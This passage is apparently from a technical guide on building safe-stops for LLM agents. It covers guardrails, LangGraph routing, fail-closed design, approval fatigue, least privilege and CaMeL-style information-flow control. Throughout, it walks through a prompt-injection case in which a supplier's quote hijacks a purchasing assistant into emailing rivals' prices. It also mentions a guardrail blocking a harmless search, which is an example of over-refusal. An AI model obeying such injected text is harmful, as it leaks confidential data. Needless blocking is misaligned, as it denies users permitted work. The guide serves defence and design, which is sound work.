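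A simpler arrangement uses two guardrails. One checks only for prompt attacks, and the workflow stops whenever it intervenes. The other masks personal data. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, only sensitive information filters can mask, so a guardrail without them can't return masked text.

| Reply from Bedrock | What the developer's code should do |
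|---|---|
| `NONE` | Return "pass" and use the original text |
| `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED`, with any finding `BLOCKED` | Return "intervene" |
| `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED`, with masking only | Continue with the masked text, if the developer has allowed masking at this step |
| An exception, a timeout or any other value | Return "error" |

The `outputs` field, which holds the returned text, is a common source of bugs. It is empty when the guardrail takes no action, contains the masked text when it masks, and contains a standard refusal configured by the developer when it blocks. Code that uses the returned text if there is any, and otherwise keeps the original, works for passed and masked texts. But for the third quote, which is blocked, it would append the refusal to the context as though the supplier had written it. The model would then compare the refusal with the other two quotes, and the run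 would continue. The code should check the guardrail's action before using the text.

The name of the value also varies within Amazon's service. AWS's *GuardrailEvent* describes a record whose action is `INTERVENED`, not `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED`. Code that stops only on the longer name would let the workflow continue after an `INTERVENED` record. Continuing only on `NONE` would prevent this, because either name would then stop the workflow.

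Bedrock also has a detect mode, useful for trying out a filter on real traffic, in which the filter reports what it finds but takes no action. If someone forgets to switch the filter back to blocking, code that relies on the action may let attacks through, so the developer should test the final configuration or also read the separate `detected` field.

Bedrock returns an exception instead of a verdict when a request lacks permission, the account exceeds its quota or the service is unavailable. The code has to turn each of these exceptions into an "error". Even a successful reply can leave part of the quote unchecked. The reply includes the number of characters the guardrail covered and the total number, and if the first is lower, the code should also return "error" unless the developer left the rest out on purpose.

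### Routing and pausing in LangGraph

LangGraph is a library from the company LangChain for writing agents as graphs. Its conditional edges can implement the safe-stop directly. According to LangChain's *Graph API*, LangGraph calls a routing function after a node runs. The function reads the current state and returns either the name of the next node or `END`, which finishes that path. The `next_step` function above could serve as a routing function with little change.

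The developer should also supply a map of the nodes that each routing function may choose. LangChain's *add_conditional_edges* warns that without a map or type hints, the drawing of the graph assumes the edge could lead to any node. A path test on that drawing would find routes that don't exist and hide the ones that matter. The test becomes informative when the map lists only the model and the stop step as the nodes that can follow the result check. LangGraph checks some of the structure when it compiles a graph, for example that no node is unconnected, but it can't identify which nodes send email, so the developer has to write the path test.

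A node can also choose its successor by returning a `Command`, which both updates the state and names the next node. If the node also has a fixed outgoing edge, LangGraph follows that edge as well, which is easy to miss. In *Is Command on JS/TS langgraph?*, juansanuy posted a chain of four nodes joined by fixed edges and asked why it behaved unexpectedly. The answer was that a jump to `END` doesn't cancel fixed edges, so the graph finishes only when no other tasks remain. In the purchasing assistant, if the result check had a fixed edge to the model and used a `Command` to stop, the buyer would see the stop message but the assistant would keep working. LangChain advises using either fixed edges or dynamic routing for each node, not both.

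A developer can suspend a run instead of ending it by calling LangGraph's `interrupt()` function, which saves the state and waits indefinitely for a reply. The function pauses the run by raising a special exception that LangGraph catches. If the developer has wrapped the call in a general `try`/`except` block, which many programmers add to make code more robust, that block catches the exception and the run doesn't pause. LangChain tells developers not to wrap the call this way.

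When someone resumes the run, LangGraph restarts the interrupted node from its first line. A node that emailed the buyer and then paused would email her again, so any notification belongs in a separate node.

LangGraph also stops a run after a fixed number of steps, 10,007 by default in recent versions. Each tool call in the purchasing assistant's graph takes four steps (model, call check, tool, result check), so the default allows about 2,500 tool calls. Comparing three quotes takes only three calls. A limit of 50 steps would leave plenty of room for that and would end a run that had strayed from the task, even if no guardrail had fired.

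### Retries, parallel branches and sub-agents

Many agents retry failed steps automatically. This helps when a network connection drops, but it can undo a safe-stop if the developer's code reports an intervention by raising an exception. According to LangChain, LangGraph's retry policy first decides whether to run the failed node again, and an error handler runs only after the retries are used up. The default policy retries most kinds of exception that a developer might define.

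Suppose a model judge flags the third quote 80% of the time, with independent errors, and the developer allows three attempts. The run stops only if the judge flags the quote on all three:

$$0.8^3 \approx 51\%$$

The retries have cut the detection rate from 80% to about 51%. A classifier that always gives the same score to the same text wouldn't have this problem, but it is safer for the check to return "intervene" as an ordinary value. The software can still retry a check that produced an error, as long as it stops after a fixed number of attempts.

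LangChain also describes a pattern for errors that the model can correct: the code writes the error into the state and calls the model again. That is sensible if the model gives a date in the wrong format. If the developer uses the same pattern for an intervention, the model gets another chance to produce a call that passes the check.

Retries can repeat an effect step too. Suppose the order system accepts an order for 40 laptops, but its confirmation arrives too late and LangGraph records a timeout. If the step has a retry policy, LangGraph runs it again by default, and the company may get 80 laptops. LangGraph discards what the failed attempt wrote to the graph's state, but it can't cancel the order. LangChain recommends an idempotency key, a reference that lets the order system recognise a repeated request. The key must be in the saved state before the step begins, because a key created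 inside the step would be different on the next attempt. An order may have gone through even if its confirmation is missing, so the fixed sentence on the buyer's screen shouldn't say that the assistant ordered nothing.

Parallel branches create a timing problem. LangGraph runs nodes in rounds called super-steps, and all nodes in a round run at the same time. A developer might hide a check's delay by starting it alongside the next model call. This is safe if every tool call waits for the check to finish. If the model's branch can reach the email tool without waiting, the email may be sent before the check finishes, and the deletion test would find this path.

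The test wouldn't find every case. Suppose the assistant handles each quote in a separate branch, and each branch checks its supplier's quote and then sends that supplier an acknowledgement. No path avoids a check, but if the first branch passes its check, it may still send its email after the third branch has reached the stop step. To prevent this, the developer can make all the branches meet before any effect step. She can also have the stop step set a flag in a database and have each effect step read the flag just before it acts. An email could still go out if the flag is set in the short gap between reading it and sending the email.

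A stop command from outside the graph may also come too late. LangGraph's graceful shutdown lets the current super-step finish and doesn't cancel tasks that are already running. This suits restarting a server, but an email the agent is already sending will still go out.

Sub-agents can also let work continue after a check fires. Suppose the assistant delegates contract searches to a second agent, and a check stops that agent. If the sub-agent returns its fixed sentence as an ordinary result, the main agent's model will process the sentence as search output and continue. The sub-agent should instead return a separate status field, which the main agent's code handles as if the intervention had occurred in the main agent. The developer also has to configure failure handling in both graphs, because LangGraph's subgraphs don't inherit the default timeouts and error handlers of the graph that contains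 them.

A stop in the main agent must also stop the sub-agent. If the sub-agent runs on another company's servers and exposes only requests and replies, the purchasing assistant can refuse the sub-agent's next reply but can't undo what the sub-agent has already done. Kachuee and colleagues state the same limit for their checks. A developer who needs a reliable stop shouldn't give such a sub-agent the authority to send email or place orders.

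### Microsoft's specification and OWASP's standard

So far, the purchasing assistant's rules are in its own code. A company with thirty agents might have thirty versions of them, written for different frameworks, and its security team would have no single place to review them. Microsoft published the Agent Control Specification to address this. The specification is open, comes with working software, and defines a file that lists which rules apply at which points in an agent's loop.

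The specification defines eight interception points. Four match the checks in the purchasing assistant's graph: on the user's input, before a tool call, after a tool call, and on the final output. Two more come before and after each model call, and the last two come at the start and end of a session. At each point, the agent's own software, called the host, sends a full description of the current situation and receives a verdict.

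Microsoft's announcement lists four verdicts (allow, warn, deny and escalate) and treats redaction as an additional effect. The version in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit replaces such effects with a fifth verdict, transform, according to the list of differences from the original in Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*.

| Verdict | What the host must do | In the purchasing assistant |
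|---|---|---|
| Allow | Proceed | Pass |
| Warn | Proceed, and record or show a warning | Pass |
| Deny | Block the action | Stop |
| Escalate | Ask for approval, or block if it has nobody to ask | Suspend |
| Transform (toolkit version) | Use the changed text in place of the original | Continue only where the developer allows masking |

A warning lets the action through, so it can't serve as a safe-stop. A denial blocks one action but doesn't end the run by itself, so the host still needs a graph in which the denial leads to the stop step.

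The specification is fail-closed. If the software that evaluates the rules breaks down, it returns deny with a reason code reserved for such errors, so a reviewer can tell a breakdown from a real refusal. The pseudocode separates "error" from "intervene" for the same reason.

Microsoft calls the system deterministic, meaning that the same rules, situation, mode and outputs from outside components give the same verdict. Those components include classifiers and model judges, so the verdict can change if a classifier scores the third quote 0.9 on one run and 0.4 on another.

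The rule engine keeps no memory between calls, so the host must describe any earlier events that a rule depends on. In Microsoft's example, an access token for the messaging service Slack may be harmless for posting a meeting summary but risky once the agent has read a confidential document. A rule based on this difference works only if the host reports that the agent read the document. Similarly, the purchasing assistant's rule against outside email after a contract search wouldn't block the email if the host left out the search. The host must also call the engine at every relevant point and obey the answer, because the engine can't block anything itself.

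Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* says the toolkit version is a public preview and its details may change before general release. The sample rule file has the version number 0.3.1-beta.

OWASP has a separate project with almost the same name and the same initials, the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*. It defines how agent platforms should expose points where outside software can observe and control them, and how that software can enforce safety policies there. The standard is now part of the OWASP GenAI Security Project, whose page for it gives no version number. A copy of the code repository, *Agent Control Standard*, labels version 0.1 a public preview, though the original may have changed since it was copied.

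In that version, an "observed agent" reports its actions to a "guardian agent". The preview covers definitions, message formats and logging requirements. The roadmap schedules a sample guardian agent for version 1 and an agent that supports denying and modifying actions for version 3. Until then, a developer who needs a safe-stop would have to build it or use other software. Microsoft's project is further along in this respect, since its example already blocks an email to an outside recipient.

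### Failing closed and failing open

MAS-Guard, built by Kachuee and colleagues, does the opposite and fails open when a verdict is missing. If its checks exceed an optional time limit, set at 45 seconds in the experiments, the software cancels them, records the timeout and lets the message or action through. Its judges also allow uncertain cases, but that is closer to setting a high threshold, because the judge has finished and given an answer. A developer could allow uncertain cases and still stop the workflow when a check breaks down.

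MAS-Guard fails closed in some cases. When a check requires a person's approval and none comes, it withholds the action. In most of the experiments, it also blocks messages between agents that the developer hasn't listed as allowed to communicate.

The argument for letting doubtful cases through is that unnecessary blocks keep the agent from completing harmless tasks. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the agent's model, MAS-Guard reduced the average attack success rate from 27.1% to 4.8%, while the score on harmless tasks fell only from 50.0% to 48.4%. When the researchers used AgentDoG to block actions in the same tests, the score on harmless tasks fell to 25.5%. In one case, AgentDoG blocked an ordinary web search for the name of the Zodiac killer, and the user got an empty answer. These results support caution about blocking, but they don't show how much risk failing open adds, since Kachuee and colleagues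 don't report how often the time limit expired.

A calculation with invented figures makes a better case for failing open. Take the same 100,000 documents a year, 10 of them hostile, as in the false alarm calculation, and suppose 1 check in 1,000 fails at random. Failing closed would stop the run for about 100 harmless documents. Failing open would let through, on average,

$$10 \times 0.001 = 0.01$$

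unchecked hostile documents a year, or one in a century. A check that misses 5% of attacks already lets through one every two years. Random failures would add very little to that.

But failures are often not random. If the permission to call the guardrail expires, every check fails from then on. An agent that fails open would keep working, and the company might not discover for weeks that it had no guardrail. An agent that fails closed would stop on its next run, and someone would fix the permission that morning. An attacker may also be able to wait for an outage or influence whether a check finishes. The estimate of one document in a century doesn't apply to either case.

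Failing closed halts every run at once during an outage. A retry helps with brief faults. If each check fails 0.1% of the time and a run has 20 checks, about 2% of runs would stop needlessly, but one retry per check would reduce that to about 0.002% if the failures are independent. In a two-hour outage the failures aren't independent, so a retry wouldn't help, and the buyers would have to compare quotes themselves for two hours.

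The purchasing assistant can tolerate that delay, since ordering laptops a few hours later does no harm. But stopping an agent that forwards temperature alarms from a cold store could spoil the stock, so those alarms need another route to a person before the developer lets the agent fail closed. A public chatbot without tools or private data might reasonably fail open, because the worst result is a bad answer.

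Some gateways control this decision with a single setting, such as "Passthrough On Error" in WSO2's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail*, which is false in the sample configuration. One setting for the whole agent is convenient, but it treats every check and source the same way. The developer of the purchasing assistant could let the result check fail open on the company's own manuals, where attacks are unlikely, as long as the check on emails and orders fails closed. She shouldn't do the same for suppliers' quotes, because a biased comparison needs no tool call and would never reach the check on emails and orders.

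## Handling a run that has been stopped

After the check flags the third quote, the buyer sees a preset message instead of a comparison. The company can end the run for good, restart it without the quote, or keep it suspended until a person decides.

### Ending, restarting or suspending

The choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and whether the company could undo the agent's next action. When hostile documents are rare, nearly all alarms are false. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for reversing an action exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever is acting must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A draft order can meet all three conditions, but a filed order fails the third because the supplier has received it, as does an email containing contract prices.

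People disagree about which actions meet these conditions. When Sufi rated 148 tools with an AI's help, only 75 ratings matched the project's own draft. A developer should treat an action as irreversible until someone has tested the undo.

| Situation | Choice |
|---|---|
| The alarm is very likely real, or nobody is available to review it | End the run |
| The alarm points to one document, the task makes sense without it, and the company can undo the remaining steps | Restart without the document |
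| The alarm is doubtful, and both dropping the document and carrying on could be costly | Suspend for a person's decision |

In the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, a classifier approves or blocks tool calls in place of the user, and the agent can continue after a block. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model receives each refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops and asks the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask. The classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls. If every block ended the session, a session of 200 harmless calls would have a 55% chance of being stopped by mistake, assuming the errors are independent.

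Letting an agent continue after an intervention gives a hijacked model more attempts. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to send data out. At that rate, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts succeeds is about 16%. A purchasing assistant that compares three quotes can stop at the first intervention, because the task takes so few calls that little work is lost.

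### Restarting from a clean context

If the result check flagged the quote, the software never added it to the context, which is still clean. If the call check stopped the contracts search instead, the quote is already in the context. The model may also have repeated the supplier's request in its own words, and deleting the quote wouldn't remove that repetition. The call check doesn't identify which quote caused the search, so all three are suspect until someone works out which one did.

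In LangGraph, a developer can start a run with an empty state by using a new thread ID, since reusing the old ID loads the old state. The developer can also branch from a checkpoint (a saved state) made before the assistant opened the quote. According to LangChain's *Use time-travel*, the steps after that checkpoint run again, including any requests to outside services, and the original history stays in storage. An email sent after the checkpoint could therefore go out twice, and reusing the old thread could bring back the suspect quote.

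For a short comparison, a new thread is simpler. It should receive the buyer's original request and the quotes that passed the checks, but no summary of the stopped run. The software should also quarantine any memory notes the assistant saved after reading the suspect text, or next month's run may load them.

### The stop record

Whoever handles the stop needs to know what happened without having to trust the agent's account of it. The purchasing assistant's software should record:

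- **The verdict:** which check fired, its version, the score of 0.9 and the threshold of 0.7.
- **The text's source:** the quote's provenance label and the position of the flagged passage.
- **The pending action:** the exact tool and arguments the model requested, or "none" if the check fired on a document.
- **Completed effects:** every email and order so far, with the mail or order system's own reference.

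OpenAI also recommends recording who started the task and which approvals applied. The list of completed effects lets a responder tell a blocked attempt from a leak that has already happened. The 2026 survey *Always-On Agents* further recommends linking each outside effect to the records that justified it. If a supplier's quote later turns out to be hostile, the company can then limit its corrections to the effects linked to that quote.

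The suspect text should stay in restricted storage, and the record should contain only a pointer to it. Otherwise, an AI system that summarises the day's alerts would read the injection too. The reviewer's screen should show the passage as plain text, with no images or working links, as on the buyer's screen. It should also label the passage as the supplier's, because an unmarked passage could be mistaken for a note from the company's security team.

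The agent shouldn't write the explanation either. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the tool results from its classifier's input, partly so that the agent's arguments can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. A persuasive explanation could mislead a human reviewer in the same way.

OpenAI also points out that stopping a run doesn't cancel access the agent has already passed to another service. Revoking that access doesn't stop work already under way, so the company needs to be able to stop the run and revoke the access.

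### Effects that came before the stop

Suppose the buyer asked for an order as well as a comparison. The assistant emails a supplier at step three and orders 40 laptops at step five, and a check stops the run at step six. This prevents further actions, but the email and the order have already gone out.

The company may be able to cancel the order, which would be a compensating action, one that reverses or reduces an earlier effect. *POLAR* (2026) traces the use of such actions in agents to the saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987. In this pattern, the developer pairs each step with an action that undoes it, and after a failure the software runs those actions in reverse order. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), the software uses a transaction log to work out what to undo instead of asking the model, which is especially useful after an injection,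 when the model's judgement is suspect.

Compensation can't always undo what the agent did. A cancelled order may carry a fee, and the third supplier will still know its rivals' prices after an apology. Restoring an old copy can also do new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, it erased edits that someone else had made after the agent's.

The step that was running when the run failed is harder to handle, because nobody knows whether it took effect. Long and Runkle (2026), in *Fault Tolerance in LangGraph*, describe a flight booking that reserves a seat, charges the customer and issues a ticket. They say that compensation should include the failed step. But their sample code records a failed payment under a name beginning with "FAILED:" and then checks for the plain name when deciding what to refund, so it would release the seat without refunding a charge that may have gone through.

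An automatic refund could also be wrong if the charge never happened. LangChain's *Fault tolerance* advises checking the operation's status with the provider before undoing it or continuing. The order's idempotency key can help the code find the right order. Cloudflare notes that each undo must be safe to repeat, so the cancellation needs an idempotency key too.

Compensation attached to LangGraph's error handlers may never run after a safe-stop, because an intervention returned as an ordinary value isn't an exception and a suspended run bypasses error handlers. The workflow graph also forbids effect steps after a stop, and cancelling an order is an effect step. A separate program that doesn't use a model should therefore read the stop record and propose the cancellation for a person to confirm.

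### Resuming a suspended run

A resumed LangGraph node runs again from the top, so code that places an order belongs after the pause. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, found that five agent frameworks treat completed work differently when they resume a run. LangGraph 1.2.9 didn't repeat completed work after an ordinary pause, but it did after a crash. CrewAI repeated completed steps even though its documentation says it won't.

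Khan also had several processes resume the same paused run at once. In most tests, the approved action ran once per process. If two managers clicked "approve" at the same time, the company could order the laptops twice. Before any step runs, Khan's fix records in a shared database that the approval has been used. His test code wasn't public when he published, so developers should test simultaneous approvals on their own systems.

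A long pause can also make an approval out of date. LangChain recommends rereading prices, stock and policy before acting. If a manager approves laptops at €900 each and the price has risen to €950 by the time the run resumes, the order needs a new approval.

### Approval fatigue

Suspending a run is useful only if the person reviewing it pays attention. Anthropic's engineers report that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. These rates don't prove that users approve dangerous actions, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% were harmless. Anthropic says most prompts are probably safe, but gives no breakdown.

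Its experiment is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so adding human review to the classifier gave little extra protection.

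The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. Still, the fall over a session is consistent with fatigue.

Letting users write rules in advance may block less overreach than asking them to approve each action. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who approved actions step by step accepted 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw in prompts. In the initial sample of 94, those who wrote their own policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the step-by-step group.

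### Fewer and more informative approvals

The company can ask people for fewer approvals by letting code decide the clear cases. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that first refuses forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and asks a person only about the rest. It sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. For the purchasing assistant, code could block any email to a supplier that contains contract prices, let the assistant open quotes, and send large orders to a manager for approval.

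Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission prompts. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changing more often. Either way, people can more easily give serious thought to one question about a whole order than to ten questions about its steps.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what a reviewer should see. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injection makes the agent build the report from raw invoice rows, and the agent then asks to send the file. The recipient and tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless on its own. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

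| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain, because the estimated difference ranges from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Reviewers may also do worse at work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe and reviewers have less reason to be suspicious.

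The purchasing assistant's screen could show that the buyer asked only for a comparison, that the email would send two suppliers' contract prices to a competitor, and that the company couldn't recall the email. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also suggests showing in the prompt whether an action is recoverable. Code should fill in these facts from the stop record.

### Alarms that deny service

Anyone who can trigger a check can stop the agent's work. A supplier that expects to lose the bid could put suspicious text in its quote to delay the purchase. If the software automatically excludes any supplier whose quote it flags, someone could send a forged quote in a rival's name to get the rival excluded.

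An attacker can also exhaust the reviewers. At five minutes each, 100 flagged quotes take more than eight hours to review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. A flood of alarms could therefore be meant to hide one that matters.

A stop should therefore affect only the run concerned, not every buyer's assistant. The software can limit how many quotes it accepts from one sender and group that sender's alarms into a single review. Staff should confirm who sent a quote before penalising the supplier. The software must not release documents automatically when the queue gets too long, because an attacker could then get a hostile quote through by filling the queue.

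### One flagged quote out of three

The buyer still needs her comparison. Suppose one in ten flagged quotes is hostile, and a hostile quote that reaches the model costs the company €20,000 on average. Dropping an honest quote costs €500 on average, because it is sometimes the best offer. A review costs €5, and the reviewer wrongly releases a quarter of hostile quotes. That release rate is close to the rate on the best screen in the approval study, and the other figures are invented.

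| What the company does with the flagged quote | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Drops it and compares the other two | 0.9 × €500 = €450 |
| Releases it without review | 0.1 × €20,000 = €2,000 |
| Has a person review it and release it if it looks harmless | €5 + 0.1 × 0.25 × €20,000 = €505 |
| Has a person copy its price, delivery time and warranty into a form | About €10 |

Having a reviewer check a quote and release it costs slightly more than dropping the quote, even if the reviewer never rejects an honest one. Having the reviewer copy the three values into a form costs much less, because the supplier's text never reaches the model, so the reviewer doesn't have to decide whether it is hostile. The form should accept only numbers, such as a warranty in months, since a free-text field could let the injection reach the model.

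The software then starts a new run with the buyer's request, the two quotes that passed and the three copied values. If nobody can review the third quote before the buyer's deadline, the software can compare the other two and name the supplier whose quote is missing, with the email and order tools still closed. The buyer can open the third quote herself before deciding whom to buy from.

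## Limiting the damage when no check fires

If every check passes the third quote and the tool calls that follow, the assistant sends the rivals' prices and the safe-stop never runs. Only limits that apply whether or not a check detects an attack can help in this run.

Let $n$ be the number of hostile quotes in a year, $p$ the chance that one of them hijacks the run, and $L$ the most a hijacked run can cost. The expected yearly loss is then at most

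$$n \times p \times L.$$

Detection lowers $p$, the chance that an attack succeeds, and limits on the agent's access lower $L$, the loss if it does. An attacker can raise $p$ by continuing to try, but this doesn't raise $L$. Suppose the agent receives 10 hostile quotes, each with a 2% chance of success (both figures are invented), and a successful attack leads it to place twenty orders just below the approval threshold, at a total cost of €98,000. The expected loss is at most €19,600. Limiting the total to €5,000 reduces that maximum to €1,000. To achieve the same reduction, detection alone would have to cut $p$ from 2% to about 0.1%.

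### Narrow permissions

Least privilege is the long-standing security rule that a program should have only the access its task needs. For the purchasing assistant, it could take this form:

| Limit | What enforces it | What a hijacked run can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison run can open only the three quotes | The file server | Misreport the quotes |
| Email goes only to company addresses | The mail server | Send text to a colleague who shouldn't see it |
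| Unapproved orders go only to approved suppliers and total at most €5,000 | The order system | Place a small order nobody wanted |
| The agent's computer can reach only the model provider and the company's own file, mail and order systems | The network | Misuse those systems within their own limits |

Either of the first two limits would have stopped the leak. The order system needs one more restriction, because a supplier reads the orders it receives. If the order form has a free-text comment field, a hijacked agent that can open contracts could put the rivals' prices there.

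Earlier rules of this kind were in the code that checks tool calls. OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. A mail server that rejects outside addresses still rejects them if the developer's call check has a bug or someone connects a second agent without one.

Permissions can also change with the task. In OpenAI's design, each task gets a token that records the task's purpose and scope, and the software exchanges this token for short-lived credentials to particular resources. If the buyer asks how the quotes compare with current contracts, her run could get a credential that covers the relevant contracts and expires when the run ends. If a run needs more access than it started with, the software should pause and request it.

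Some coding agents enforce permissions by comparing the text of each command with a list of allowed and forbidden patterns. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, call this brittle and cite a bug from March 2026 that let some commands past Claude Code's rules. They propose giving the agent an unforgeable token for a folder instead. The agent can pass the token on or narrow it to one file, but it cannot name a file outside the folder.

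### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Even with narrow permissions, the developer has to decide which ones are dangerous together. Willison (2025) lists three capabilities in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that let an attacker steal data when one agent has them all: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The purchasing assistant has all three because it can open the contracts folder, read suppliers' quotes and send email. Removing any one of them prevents a supplier from using the assistant to steal the contracts.

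Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't run autonomously. At a minimum, it needs a person's approval or some other reliable validation.

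The trifecta covers only data theft. The Rule of Two also covers damage, because B includes sensitive systems and C includes any change of state. The difference shows in some versions of the purchasing assistant:

| What the assistant can use | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes, contracts and outside email | Warns | Warns |
| Quotes and the order system, with no private data | No warning | Warns, because the order system is sensitive and an order changes state |
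| Quotes and contracts, with an answer on a screen that loads nothing from outside | No warning | No warning |
| Contracts and outside email, but no quotes | Warns if suppliers wrote any of the contract text | Warns for the same reason |

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the wider scope but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe", because an agent without private data can still do harm if untrusted text can make it change things. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that access to any sensitive system counts as B, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter much, for example in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend on what the developer calls sensitive. A developer who thinks B means only "private data" would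 wrongly approve the second version in the table.

Meta's example of a travel assistant resembles the purchasing case. The assistant reads the web and has the user's private information, so Meta restricts C. A person confirms every reservation or payment, and the assistant can't visit web addresses it has composed itself. The buyer's company could similarly let its own assistant read quotes and contracts freely while a person approves each outside email and order.

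An agent can also change configuration during a session, as long as the change breaks the attack route. The purchasing assistant could email suppliers while it reads their quotes, then lose access to outside email once it opens a contract. This restriction must last for the rest of the run because the contract stays in the context.

Both rules are easy to apply at a design meeting, but they are coarse because they depend only on what an agent can reach, regardless of what it puts in a particular message. An email asking a supplier to confirm a delivery date is treated the same as one containing the rivals' prices.

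### Labels that follow the text

Information-flow control makes finer distinctions. The software carries provenance labels, like those on the quotes, through every step and refuses an effect step if the labels break a rule. Zhou and colleagues use two-part labels that record which sources influenced the data and who may read it.

If the software computes a value $y$ from inputs $x_1$ to $x_n$, every source of every input becomes a source of $y$, and only people who may read all the inputs may read $y$:

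$$\text{sources}(y) = \text{sources}(x_1) \cup \dots \cup \text{sources}(x_n)$$

$$\text{readers}(y) = \text{readers}(x_1) \cap \dots \cap \text{readers}(x_n)$$

Suppose the company's policy has two rules for email. The recipient's address may come only from the buyer or the company's records, and the recipient must be allowed to read the email's body. As with the assistant's summaries, everything in the context counts as an input to whatever the model writes.

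By the time the hijacked assistant outputs the email call, the labels are these:

| Text or value | Sources | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's request | Buyer | Purchasing staff |
| The third quote | Third supplier | Purchasing staff, third supplier |
| The contract prices | Company, first and second suppliers | Purchasing staff |
| The email's recipient and body | All of the above | Purchasing staff |

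The call breaks both rules: the sources of the recipient's address include the suppliers, and the third supplier isn't allowed to read the body. The software refuses the call and goes to the safe-stop. It would have done so even if every classifier had scored the quote 0, because neither rule depends on the quote's wording.

The same labels can block legitimate work. Suppose the buyer types her manager's address and asks the assistant to email him the comparison. The model outputs the address after reading the quotes, so the address carries the suppliers' labels and the software refuses to send the email. This is called over-tainting, where labels spread to values that the untrusted text didn't affect.

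*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes several ways to track information flow more precisely. Some systems keep untrusted data in variables that software can track, some run the agent several times and compare the results, and some use a language model to inspect the flow. According to the survey, the variables reduce over-tainting while keeping the deterministic guarantee. A language model's judgement about the flow would be another estimate that could be wrong.

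Several systems now take a similar approach. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) groups CaMeL with Microsoft's FIDES and with Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources influenced a sensitive argument.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two models. A privileged model can call tools but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The quarantined model's output goes into a variable that the privileged model can use without seeing the contents.

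Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that using separate privileged and quarantined models isn't enough. In the DeepMind example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An injection in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model then sends the document to the wrong person, even though it never reads the injection.

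CaMeL adds labels to the variables:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program and keeps track of which variables came from which others.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model, which can have to answer in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
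5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It can run the call, refuse it or ask the user.

For the buyer's comparison, the program might be:

```
terms = []
for name in ["quote1", "quote2", "quote3"]:
    text = open_quote(name)
    terms.append(quarantined_model("Find price, delivery and warranty", text))
show_buyer(make_table(terms))
```

The program has no step that searches contracts or sends email, and nothing in the third quote can add one. The supplier's request reaches only the quarantined model, which can at worst return wrong terms for that quote.

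If the buyer also asks the assistant to email the cheapest supplier about delivery, the program will include an email call whose address may come from a quote. A policy could allow the email if the address is in the company's supplier records and otherwise require the buyer's approval. The manager's address doesn't pose this risk, because the privileged model copies it from the request before any quote is opened.

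The DeepMind paper says CaMeL "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark", but later comparisons by other researchers show that it greatly reduces the number of tasks completed. Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their own system, ELBA, on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with four recent models. With policies on, ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL. No attack succeeded against either system even with the policies off, so this test didn't show which was safer.

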